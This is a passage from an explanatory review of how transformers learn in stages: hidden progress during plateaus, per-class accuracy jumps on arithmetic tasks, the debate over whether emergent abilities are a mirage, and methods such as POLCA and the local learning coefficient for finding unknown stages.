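The addition models had almost no loss before the removal, so they were essentially fully trained. The test therefore shows that a finished model uses the carry, but it doesn't show whether the model was already using it during the plateau. For many quiet features, the probes also became less accurate again after the loss dropped, perhaps because the model had begun to store the information differently. The 2025 version by Naidu and colleagues adds that the features don't always appear in the order in which the standard algorithm computes them.

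### Attention during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu tracked attention directly. In their main task, the model had to copy the first of 16 numbers and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For example, an input beginning 3, 5, 16 gives an output beginning 3, 8, 4. Every update used new examples, so memorisation played no part in the plateau.

For each output number, the task determines which one or two input numbers matter. The researchers measured the share of attention that went to these positions:

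$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

Here *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, and Ω is the set of useful pairs. The measure rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the whole run. It increased noticeably between updates 50 and 150, while the loss hardly fell.

Multiplying the attention at the useful positions by ten from the start made training faster, and halving it made training slower. The plateau disappeared when the model started with the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained model and only the later layers were trained. Starting with the fully trained model's embeddings and output layer did not help, nor did starting with its layers between attention and output.

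This resembles the Collatz experiments, where a trained encoder helped but a trained decoder did not. Gopalani and Hu conclude that the slow component is the one whose trained version removes the plateau. By the same reasoning, the slow component in the Collatz model would be the encoder, which is the opposite of Gomezjurado Gonzalez's conclusion.

Some of the hidden change during the plateau moved the model away from a solution. In the first 50 or so updates, it began to output the same number at adjacent positions about 80 percent of the time, and its activations at different positions became almost parallel. This also happened early in the training of language models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the average similarity between activations, where 1 means parallel, fell from 0.93 at update 150 to 0.43 at update 600.

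### Why attention may have to wait

In October 2026, a proof explained why attention may start to learn late. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It has to decide whether a string of symbols contains a particular symbol, which it must discover from examples. Its output for a string *w* is

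$$f(w) = \sum_i \beta_i\,\gamma_i(w) - 1$$

where γ is the share of attention on symbol *i* and β is that symbol's output weight. In the ideal solution, β is 2 for the target and 0 for every other symbol, and all the attention goes to the target whenever it is present. The output is then 1 if the string contains the target and −1 if it doesn't.

The softmax formula gives the effect of a small change in α, the attention score of symbol *i*:

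$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = \gamma_i\left(\beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j\gamma_j\right)$$

If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol. Moving attention from one symbol to another then makes no difference to the output, so the gradient for the attention scores is zero. The output weights have to differ before the network can learn which symbol to attend to.

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that updating the output layer once, then attention once, and then training the output layer further can bring the loss as close to zero as desired. If the single attention update comes first, the model can't learn at least one target symbol, however long the output layer trains afterwards. Training only attention or only the output layer also fails.

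Ordinary training followed a similar order. With 50 possible symbols, the output weights began to separate first. Attention started to shift at about update 31 and had almost finished shifting at update 127. Training in three phases matched ordinary training on five of the six tasks tested. On the sixth, which required two different symbols to be present, the three-phase model reached 93 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for ordinary training.

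The proof makes it harder to identify a single slow component. Attention may hold back accuracy, as Gopalani and Hu found, but its own learning may depend on the output layer learning first. Supplying a finished component removes both delays at once, so the experiment can't show which came first. The proof covers only one layer and a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't establish that the Collatz encoder and decoder learn in this order.

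No one yet knows whether Charton and Narayanan's long-step models begin to recognise a class before they can answer its inputs correctly. The plateau at 37.5 percent in an odd base would be a good place to test this, because the next step requires the third bit from the right. If a probe could read this bit increasingly well before the model's accuracy rose, the model would be making hidden progress. Removing the bit from the activations at each checkpoint would then show when the model starts to use it.

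## Does every step mean that a new class was learned?

No, accuracy also jumps when a model acquires a skill that improves its answers on all inputs, or when it changes its answer for a class it could already recognise. Exact-match scoring can also make a gradual improvement look like a jump. These cases can look the same in a curve of overall accuracy, but the accuracy on each class and the loss usually distinguish them.

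### Skills that apply to every input

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on puzzles from Alchemy, a benchmark about stones and potions. Every stone has a colour, a size and a roundness, each with three possible values, and a reward of −3, −1, +1 or +15, which makes 108 possible stones. Each puzzle uses eight of them, arranged like the corners of a cube, and a potion turns a stone into one of its neighbours. The potions form three pairs with opposite effects, one pair for each axis of the cube.

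In the main task, the model receives 16 examples, each containing a stone, a potion and the resulting stone. The examples cover only two of the three potion pairs, and the model must predict what a potion from the missing pair does to a given stone. The researchers tested the model on puzzles that did not appear in training.

Without the missing pair, the examples link the stones into two separate groups of four, like the top and bottom faces of a cube. A missing potion always takes a stone from one half to the other. A correct answer therefore meets three conditions. It is one of the eight stones in the puzzle (*A*), it lies in the other half (*B*), and it is exactly the right stone (*C*). Overall accuracy is the product

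$$P(C) = P(A)\;P(B \mid A)\;P(C \mid A \cap B)$$

where the second factor is the share of answers in the right half among those that meet condition *A*, and the third is the share of exactly right answers among those that also meet condition *B*.

When a model learns separate input classes, its overall accuracy is the sum of each class's contribution, but here it is the product of the success rates on skills that every question requires. A model that has learned only to answer with one of the eight stones scores 1 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5 percent, on every kind of question.

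The factors rose at different times:

| Epochs | Factor that rose | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 | *P*(*A*) | To name a stone from the puzzle |
| 100 to 240 | *P*(*C* given *A* and *B*) | To pick the right stone whenever its answer was in the right half |
| 220 to 320 | *P*(*B* given *A*) | To pick the right half |

The model could find the right stone within a half before it could find the right half, which Saha and colleagues explain by the rewards. A potion always changes the reward by one level, so a stone with a reward of +15 can only become a stone with a reward of +1. Exactly three stones in the puzzle have a reward of +1, and they are the three neighbours of the +15 stone. Two of them are in the wrong half and the third is the answer. A model that picks one of the three at random therefore picks the right half only a third of the time, but whenever it does,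 it also picks the right stone. This also explains why the share of answers in the right half fell for a while during the second stage.

The same is true of the stone with −3. For the other six stones, the reward leaves four candidates (the three neighbours and the opposite corner of the cube), two in each half. The reward alone should therefore help less with these stones, and the model did learn them later. So even a skill that applies to every question can improve some answers sooner than others.

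To test the explanation, the researchers hid rewards from the model at every checkpoint, without retraining it. They replaced the reward with an "unknown" token, set its embedding to zero, or blocked attention to it. When they hid only the reward of the stone in the question, all three methods reversed the order, and the model became better at choosing the half than at choosing the stone within it. Overall accuracy rose above 40 percent but stayed below 100. When they hid every reward, accuracy stayed below 10 percent, but this is weaker evidence about the cue because the reward is also part of the answer.

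The reversed order supports the explanation, but it shows only what a model trained with the cue can do without it. A model that never had the cue might learn something different first.

A second task gave the model examples of all the potions and asked for the result of using two to five in a row. The model first learned to answer with one of the eight stones, then with one that the given number of potions could produce, and finally with the correct one. With two potions, three stones are possible, so these stages correspond to accuracies of 1/8, 1/3 and 1. Longer sequences did not noticeably delay the stages.

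### Grammar rules as stages in the loss

Learning a skill can also produce a step in the loss. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, Jack Parley trained GPT-2-style transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar with three layers of rules. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the layer below, and the symbols in the bottom layer are the tokens the model sees. The model had to predict the last token of a sentence from the rest. Parley tested it on sentences in which every rule had produced three symbols. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences had this form.

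Prediction is difficult because the input doesn't mark the boundaries between groups. The last three tokens may come from one rule, or the last two may form a pair that happens to follow an unrelated token. A model that has learned more rules can rule out more of the wrong groupings, which leaves fewer choices for the last token. The table gives approximate losses for each stage, calculated from Parley's formulas for the grammar in the experiment. A model that has to choose among *n* equally likely tokens achieves a loss of ln *n*.

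| Stage | What the model uses | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The two previous tokens, without knowing whether the last group has two or three tokens | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| 1b | The two previous tokens, knowing that the last group has three | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 2 | The two lowest layers of rules | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 3 | All three layers | 0.26 | 1.3 |

The loss curve levelled off near the predicted values. The final loss is above zero because the rest of the sentence doesn't always determine the last token.

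The inside-outside algorithm is the best possible method for this task. The inside pass starts from the tokens and works out which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass starts from the whole sentence and uses the context of each stretch to rule out symbols that don't fit. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" must continue with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The inside pass combines the words into a phrase about keys, and the outside pass uses the phrase's role as the subject to predict a plural verb.

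Parley used probes to look for the hidden symbols that each stage requires. At stage 1b, a probe could read the symbol above the second-last group of three tokens. The symbol above the third-last group became readable at stage 2, and the one above the first nine tokens at stage 3. In trained models with 6 and 12 layers, the deepest of these symbols was readable from the middle layer onwards, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction of the last token. This is the order of the inside and outside passes. The match in timing supports the account of the stages, but Parley did not test whether the model uses these symbols.

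These stages differ from learning a class because the same rules help with many different sentences, though not equally. Deeper rules add nothing if the two tokens before the last one already determine it.

### A new answer for an old class

A model can also gain or lose accuracy while its knowledge stays almost the same. In the usual divisor experiments, when models can't tell a group of pairs apart, they predict the group's most common GCD for all of them. To see what happens when no answer is the most common, Charton trained models on pairs in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common.

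In base 10, one model's accuracy on the natural test set was 81 percent at epoch 266, 6 percent at epoch 267 and 4 percent at epoch 268. On the balanced test set, it got 14, 14 and 15 GCDs right. It still sorted the pairs into much the same groups, but it gave many groups a different answer:

| GCDs in the group | Epoch 266 | Epoch 267 | Epoch 268 | Epoch 269 | Epoch 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
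| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, … | 1 | 19 or 11 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| 2, 6, 14, 18, … | 2 | 66 | 26 | 62 | 66 |
| 4, 12, … | 44 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 4 |
| 5, 15, … | 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 5 |

GCDs of 1 and 2 make up about 61 and 15 percent of natural test pairs, so no longer getting either right lowers accuracy by about 76 percentage points. A GCD of 4, which the model newly got right at epoch 267, adds about four points. Adding up the frequencies of all the GCDs the model gets right gives about 80, 6 and 4 percent for the three epochs, close to the measured values.

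Charton describes the choice of answer as somewhat random. A likely reason is that the group in the first row has 40 equally common members. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving each a probability of about 1 in 40, so a tiny change in the weights can make a different answer the most likely one for the whole group at once. The test loss stayed flat during these swings, which fits this explanation.

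The number of correct GCDs was a better measure of what the model had learned. The model outputs one member of a group as its answer for every GCD in that group, so it gets exactly one of them right, whichever member it outputs. The number of correct GCDs therefore equals the number of groups. In base 10, this number rose in steps from 10 to 17 as the models learned new tests of divisibility.

In base 1,000, the model had 14 groups by epoch 180. It learned to recognise multiples of 11 by about epoch 220, multiples of 3 by epoch 260 and multiples of 7 by epoch 400, when it got 41 GCDs right. Charton attributes the unusual order, with 11 before 3, to the equal frequencies. But multiples of 3 were still more frequent, since they make up 33 of the first 100 numbers and multiples of 11 only nine.

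The model's answers also became less regular. At epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers for pairs with a GCD of 1, none of them for more than 13 percent of those pairs. It then began to learn individual GCDs, starting with the largest. By epoch 740 it got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, but it was correct on only 43 percent of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74 percent with a GCD of 2 and 85 percent with a GCD of 3. These three GCDs make up about 83 percent of natural test pairs, so the model's accuracy on natural test pairs was at most about 60 percent, no better than always answering 1.

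### Jumps that come from the scoring

If an answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its exact-match accuracy is *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. For ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token (percent) | Exact-match accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 11 |
| 90 | 35 |
| 95 | 60 |
| 99 | 90 |

A model that improves steadily from 50 to 80 percent accuracy per token appears to learn almost nothing, and then seems to master the task as it improves from 80 to 99 percent. On a test set of 100 inputs, a model at 50 percent per token would probably get every answer wrong and seem to have no ability.

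*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates how much later improvement becomes visible when answers are longer. Suppose the error rate on each part of an answer falls as *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where *N* is model size. Then a model must be about *k*<sup>1/α</sup> times as large to reach the same exact-match accuracy on answers with *k* parts as on answers with one part. For ten parts and α = 1/2, it must be 100 times as large.

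This effect is central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of score. The argument concerns models of different sizes, but it applies equally to one model during training.

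Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose suddenly in the larger models. They also scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. A larger test set also showed that the small models were above chance even on exact-match accuracy.

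Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which counts only whether the model's top choice is right. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, so some should show a jump by chance. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by counting a success only when the model classified several images in a row correctly. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they did not rule out such abilities in language models.

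### Replies to the mirage argument

A smooth score isn't necessarily a better one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, argues that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill. For 4,237 + 5,487, the correct answer is 9,724. The answers 9,725 and 1,724 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds that remain when performance is scored differently. They trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared each model's test results with its training loss. On eight of 12 datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, performance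 stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with scores that can change gradually. The probability that the models gave to the correct choice showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices, began to fall before the threshold and fell further after it. The early fall doesn't have to mean that the models knew more, because a model can lower its score just by becoming less confident. With four choices, a model that is certain of a random answer has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives each choice 25 percent has a score of 0.75.

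This is good evidence that the scoring did not create the threshold. But performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the improvement started late but did not come in a sudden step.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, the loss on individual examples and internal representations.

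### Can scoring explain the arithmetic steps?

In the Collatz task, scoring can't explain why the same model is nearly perfect on one class and nearly always wrong on another. Charton and Narayanan's base 11 model was correct on 99.9 percent of inputs that leave a remainder of 1 or 9 when divided by 16, and on 96.6 percent of those that leave 11. For every other remainder, it was correct on less than 1 percent of inputs.

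The answers in all these classes are of similar length, usually about 12 digits. If errors in different digits were independent, 99.9 percent exact-match accuracy would require each digit to be right 99.99 percent of the time, while accuracy below 1 percent would require less than about 68 percent per digit. Real errors are not independent, but exact-match scoring of answers of the same length can't produce such a large difference between classes if the model performs equally well on them. The wrong answers also fit a pattern of using loop lengths that are too short, rather than being nearly right with a few scattered mistakes.

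Exact-match scoring could still make each Collatz step look steeper than it is. If accuracy per digit on one class rose steadily from 60 percent to almost 100 percent, exact-match accuracy on 12-digit answers would start at 0.2 percent, reach only 28 percent when accuracy per digit was 90 percent, and make most of its rise after that. The evidence for a difference between classes is therefore stronger than the evidence that a model learns each one suddenly.

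This effect can explain less of the divisor steps. In base 1,000, every GCD up to 100 is a single digit, so exact match depends on little more than the accuracy of that digit. In large bases, the loss also dropped suddenly when the models learned new GCDs.

### How to check what a step means

The four explanations predict different changes in class accuracy and loss:

| Cause of the step | Accuracy on each class | Loss |
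|---|---|---|
| The model learns a new class | Rises from near 0 to near 100 percent on that class | Drops mainly on that class |
| The model acquires a general skill | Rises on most or all classes, often to an intermediate level | Drops on most or all classes |
| The model changes its answer for a group | Rises on one class in the group and falls on another | Barely changes |
| The score exaggerates gradual progress | Rises on all classes that improve gradually | Falls smoothly |

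More than one cause can be at work in the same step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claimed jump with a continuous score, separate results for easy and hard inputs, and measures of internal progress. For staged learning, five checks are especially useful:

1. Measure accuracy on each class before and after the step. In Charton's base 10 experiment, this shows at once that the model lost GCDs of 1 and 2 and gained 4 and 10.

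2. Measure the loss per token, separately for each class. If exact-match accuracy jumps but the loss falls smoothly on every class, and not just on average, the score probably created the step.

3. Train the model from several random seeds and plot each run separately. If ten runs jump from 0 to 100 percent at different times, their average rises gradually. Some runs may never reach a stage at all. In the Alchemy task with the missing potions, Saha and colleagues tried 54 combinations of seeds and training settings. All of them reached the first two stages, but only about 7 percent reached the last. Their main curves show the earliest successful run for each seed, so they describe how successful models learn, not how a typical run ends.

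4. Test the model often enough to see how long the step takes. With a test every 50 epochs, nobody could have distinguished the five-epoch jump on a GCD of 3 in base 1,000 from a rise that took ten times as long. Comparisons between models of different sizes have the same problem. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues studied had only four sizes, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

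5. Confirm the classes on fresh data. Researchers who try many ways of grouping the inputs will find some groups with perfect or zero accuracy by chance. Suppose a model is right on half of all inputs, with no pattern, and someone sorts 5,000 of them into 1,000 groups of five. About 31 groups will contain only correct answers and about 31 only wrong ones. On new inputs from the same groups, accuracy will return to about 50 percent. If the groups are real classes, it will stay close to 100 or 0.

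## How are stages found when the classes are unknown?

Researchers look for unknown stages by grouping examples whose losses fall at the same times, grouping examples whose gradients point in the same direction, or measuring how the shape of the loss around the model's weights changes during training. Each method has revealed structure that isn't visible in the total loss. But the experiments used small models, and a person still has to work out what each group or stage means.

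For the divisor and Collatz tasks, number theory suggests which inputs might belong together. There is no similar guide for ordinary text, where predicting one word can require grammar, facts and memory of an earlier phrase all at once. A language model's total loss also falls smoothly, which would happen whether the model learned gradually or in many small steps.

### Grouping examples by their loss curves

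The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of test examples, record the loss on each one at many checkpoints, and group the examples with similar curves. If a model learns a class around update 4,000, the loss on all examples in that class should drop around then. Two classes that the model learns at the same time will end up in one group.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this on a task where they knew the classes. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on each of the 5,000 output digits of 1,250 test sums.

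Every output digit has a place (ones, tens, hundreds or thousands), and it may or may not need a carry. In 457 + 368 = 825, for example, the ones add up to 15, so the tens digit needs a carry. With that carry, the tens add up to 12, so the hundreds digit needs one too.

Clustering the loss curves largely recovered the place of each digit, because the model learns the four places at different times. It didn't separate the digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. Even in the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51 percent of the digits needed one, which is hardly above chance. With random digits, about 45 percent of tens digits and 50 percent of hundreds digits need a carry.

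Carrying is hard to find this way because each digit's loss curve combines the effects of more than one skill, and the differences between digit places are much larger than the effect of carrying.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to separate the skills. It divides each change in an example's loss among several directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes across all the weights, such as raising one weight by 2 for every decrease of 1 in another.

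Let *L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) be the loss on example *x* at checkpoint *t*. By the next checkpoint, this loss has changed by approximately

$$L_{t+1}(x) - L_t(x) \approx \sum_{b} g_b(x)\, d_b$$

where the sum runs over the chosen directions *b*, each a vector of length 1. For each direction, *g*<sub>*b*</sub>(*x*) is the slope of the example's loss along it at checkpoint *t*, which is the dot product of *b* with the gradient. The other factor, *d*<sub>*b*</sub>, is the distance the weights moved along it, which is the dot product of *b* with the total change in the weights.

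Suppose an update moves the weights by 0.01 along each of two directions. One digit's loss has a slope of −2 along the first direction and 0 along the second, while another digit's loss has a slope of −1 along both. Both losses fall by 0.02, so their curves look the same. POLCA attributes the first digit's improvement entirely to the first direction and divides the second digit's improvement equally between the two.

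The full procedure for the addition model has four steps:

1. Every 200 updates, find the direction along which the average loss curves most, leaving out directions already chosen. This gives 50 directions.
2. Split each digit's loss changes among the directions and add them up over time. Each digit now has a separate curve for every direction.
3. Discard the directions along which the average loss rises over the whole of training. For each remaining direction, also discard the digits whose loss rises along it, which removes nearly half of them on average.
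4. Cluster the remaining curves, separately for each direction.

The formula above assumes that the slope stays the same while the weights move. This is a risky assumption for POLCA, which deliberately picks directions where the loss curves strongly. The full method therefore adds a correction for curvature,

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\lambda_b(x)\,d_b^2$$

where λ is the curvature of the example's loss along *b*. Computing this curvature for every example would take too long. Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature of the average loss, scaled by how much the slope changed for this example compared with the average. In effect, the correction replaces the slope at the start of the interval with the mean of the slopes at its start and end.

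| What the researchers clustered | Carries in the purest carry cluster (percent) | Clusters with a late breakthrough (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | 51.4 | 0 |
| Loss changes between checkpoints | 52.4 | 0 |
| Loss changes split by single weights | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 94.8 | 30.7 |
| POLCA | 97.3 | 35.5 |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2 | 3.1 |

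Splitting the loss brought most of the improvement, and the curvature correction added little. Even random directions gave a cluster in which 90 percent of the digits needed a carry. The purest POLCA cluster contained only 74 percent of the relevant carries that the algorithm had assigned to any cluster.

The last column depends on the definition of a breakthrough. Kangaslahti and colleagues define it as the moment when a curve accelerates most, and count a cluster if this moment falls, on average, after update 1,000, by which point the average loss has levelled off. Every curve has such a moment, even one that only wobbles. The column is therefore evidence that groups change at different times, but weaker evidence that the changes are sudden.

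The comparison is also somewhat biased towards POLCA. Clustering plain loss curves gives one set of clusters, whereas POLCA gives a set for each direction, and the table reports the best cluster from all the sets. The researchers also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. If the classes were unknown, nobody could tune the settings this way or identify the purest cluster.

### Grammatical groups in Wikipedia text

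Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a three-layer language model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They tracked the loss on 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and discarded four directions along which the average loss rose.

To name the clusters, the researchers used a program that labels each word's part of speech. They gave a cluster a simple label if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 percent of its examples at the predicted token or at any one of the three tokens before it. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one such cluster. They then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples closest to the centre of each cluster.

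One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". A third cluster, along the same direction as the second, contained noun phrases that look similar but don't rename anything, such as items in a list. The curves of the second and third clusters mirrored each other, so a change in the weights that helped with one tended to hurt the other.

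Some clusters changed suddenly along a direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found sudden changes only very early in training, and the only skill it found was the simple one of completing multi-token nouns.

These results are less certain than those for addition, because there was no list of correct classes to check them against. The labelling also favours grammar, since a cluster of sentences about geography would receive no label unless it also had a typical pattern of parts of speech. The experiment therefore shows that some clusters are grammatical, but not that grammar is the main thing the model learns in steps.

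### Grouping examples by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens with a method that needs only one trained model. They reasoned that if a model uses the same part of its network for two predictions, changing the weights in that part should affect both. The two losses should then have similar gradients. For tokens *i* and *j* with gradients *g*, the similarity is

$$\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

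It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a 19-million-parameter language model predicted with more than about 90 percent confidence. They calculated the similarity of every pair and sorted the tokens into 400 clusters, many of which had a recognisable theme. In one cluster, the correct tokens differed, but each continued a sequence of numbers.

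Most clusters, however, consisted of predictions of a single token. The contexts in a cluster usually had something more in common, but the researchers judged this only by reading the examples. They also had to choose the number of clusters themselves, and the method assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which they consider unlikely.

The cluster sizes gave a weak test of the quantization hypothesis, the idea that models learn separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law. Based on how loss falls as models get larger, Michaud and colleagues expected cluster sizes to decrease with an exponent of about 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

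A more basic limitation is that a single trained model contains no record of when it learned each skill. Applying the method to successive checkpoints would not fully solve this, because Michaud and colleagues included only tokens that the model already predicted well.

### Adding time to the gradients

In September 2026, Minniti and colleagues used gradients from many checkpoints to find both the groups and the times at which a model learns them. For each prediction *e*, they estimated how much the training between two checkpoints should reduce its loss:

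$$P(e,t) = \Lambda_t\,\langle \nabla L_e, \nabla L_{\text{train}}\rangle$$

Here Λ is the sum of the learning rates over the interval, ∇*L*<sub>*e*</sub> is the gradient for this prediction, and ∇*L*<sub>train</sub> is the average gradient over the training data. The reduction is large when the change that helps the average example also helps this prediction. With plain gradient descent, the reduction is the quantity that POLCA splits up, with the sign reversed. Minniti and colleagues split it by network layer instead of by direction.

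They then approximated the resulting table of predictions and times, for each layer, as a sum of a few units:

$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t)$$

Each unit *q* has a membership *a* and a time profile ρ. The membership is 1 for predictions that benefit from the unit and 0 for all others, and the time profile shows when the model learns the unit. The procedure adds one unit at a time and stops when the next unit would explain less than 3 percent of the variation in its layer.

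The researchers tested the procedure on a three-layer transformer trained on only 300 numbers to turn numerals into English, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". The procedure found 13 units. The model had almost fully learned three of them before the first saved checkpoint, and it learned the other ten between about updates 250 and 1,500.

The procedure doesn't force the time profiles to be sudden, so the fairly distinct steps in which the model learned the units are informative. However, the procedure does assume that membership is all-or-nothing. The number of units, 13, also depends on the stopping rule, since a finer analysis of the same model used 22.

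To check whether the units describe the model's behaviour, Minniti and colleagues built a second network around them, with about a third as many parameters as the transformer. It chose the same next word as the transformer in 85 percent of cases. They also tried to describe each of its 39 components with one or two simple properties, such as the previous word or a digit of the input. For 23 components, the description worked well on predictions they had not used to choose it.

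The units the transformer learned later tended to be rarer and to involve more of the network. This fits the researchers' theory that both frequency and difficulty decide the order of learning. They have not yet tested the method on natural language, and they don't know whether different training runs would give the same units.

### Measuring the shape of the loss

The third kind of search measures how many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, rather than sorting examples. The quantity it uses is called the local learning coefficient.

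Start from weights where the loss is at a minimum, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume *V* of this region. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases, the volume follows

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Three examples with two weights, *u* and *v*, show what it measures:

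| Loss | Coefficient λ | How much the region shrinks when ε becomes 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | 1 | 100 times |
| *u*² | 1/2 | 10 times |
| *u*⁴ | 1/4 | About 3 times |

In the first example, changing either weight raises the loss. In the second, *v* has no effect, so the region is a long strip that only gets narrower. In the third, *v* still has no effect, and small changes in *u* barely raise the loss. A low coefficient therefore means the model has many ways to change its weights without losing accuracy. One can also read the coefficient as a measure of the complexity of the model's solution.

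Nobody can measure this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the coefficient with a random walk through nearby weights. The walk is biased toward weights with a low loss, and a penalty keeps it close to the checkpoint. The coefficient is low if the average loss along the walk is only slightly higher than the loss at the checkpoint.

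The idea that this coefficient could reveal stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With *n* examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where *L* is the average loss. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.5 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.4 and a coefficient of 30. The simpler solution has the lower total until *n* reaches about 1,460, and then the more accurate one takes over. The preferred solution therefore changes abruptly as the number of examples grows.

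Hoogland and colleagues use Bayesian inference only as an analogy for ordinary training, which is a different process. The coefficient is also defined only at a minimum, and a model usually isn't at one during training, but the researchers report that their estimates were stable throughout training if the penalty was strong enough.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. They plotted the estimated coefficient over time and placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly flattened. The model changes during the stages between these flat points, whereas in an accuracy curve the flat stretches are the stages and the steps separate them.

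This gave five stages. The researchers then measured the model's behaviour and attention to find out what had changed in each:

| Updates | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token |
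| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two heads in the second layer became induction heads |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Induction heads let a model continue a phrase from earlier in the same text. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later another "the". Heads in the first layer store the previous token, "the", at the position of "cat". An induction head at the second "the" uses this stored information to attend to "cat" and makes "cat" more likely as the next token.

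In another case of hidden progress, the heads that later worked together in this way began to exchange information in the second stage, before the attention patterns or the outputs showed it.

Training runs with other random starting weights had similar stage boundaries. But the study doesn't show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model, or the reverse. The coefficient indicates when to look, but the researchers still had to know what to look for. They could recognise induction heads because earlier work had described them. They found no explanation for the fall in the coefficient during the third stage, and the usual theories of staged learning only describe solutions that become more complex.

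A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, shows that the average loss can fail to reveal a stage. In each test sequence, the model was given pairs of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule and had to apply that rule to a new input. It first learned to predict zero regardless of the examples, and then, between updates 1,000 and 40,000, learned to infer the rule from them. In the next two stages, its predictions kept improving for typical sequences but got worse for sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final layers also shrank to zero.

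*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found a structure in the 3-million-parameter model that the first study had missed. The researchers measured how small changes to each of the model's 16 attention heads affect the prediction of individual tokens, which gives 16 numbers per token. They then drew a map that placed tokens with similar numbers close together. Some spaces and line breaks separated from the rest during the second and third stages, which led them to a previously unknown mechanism for counting spaces.

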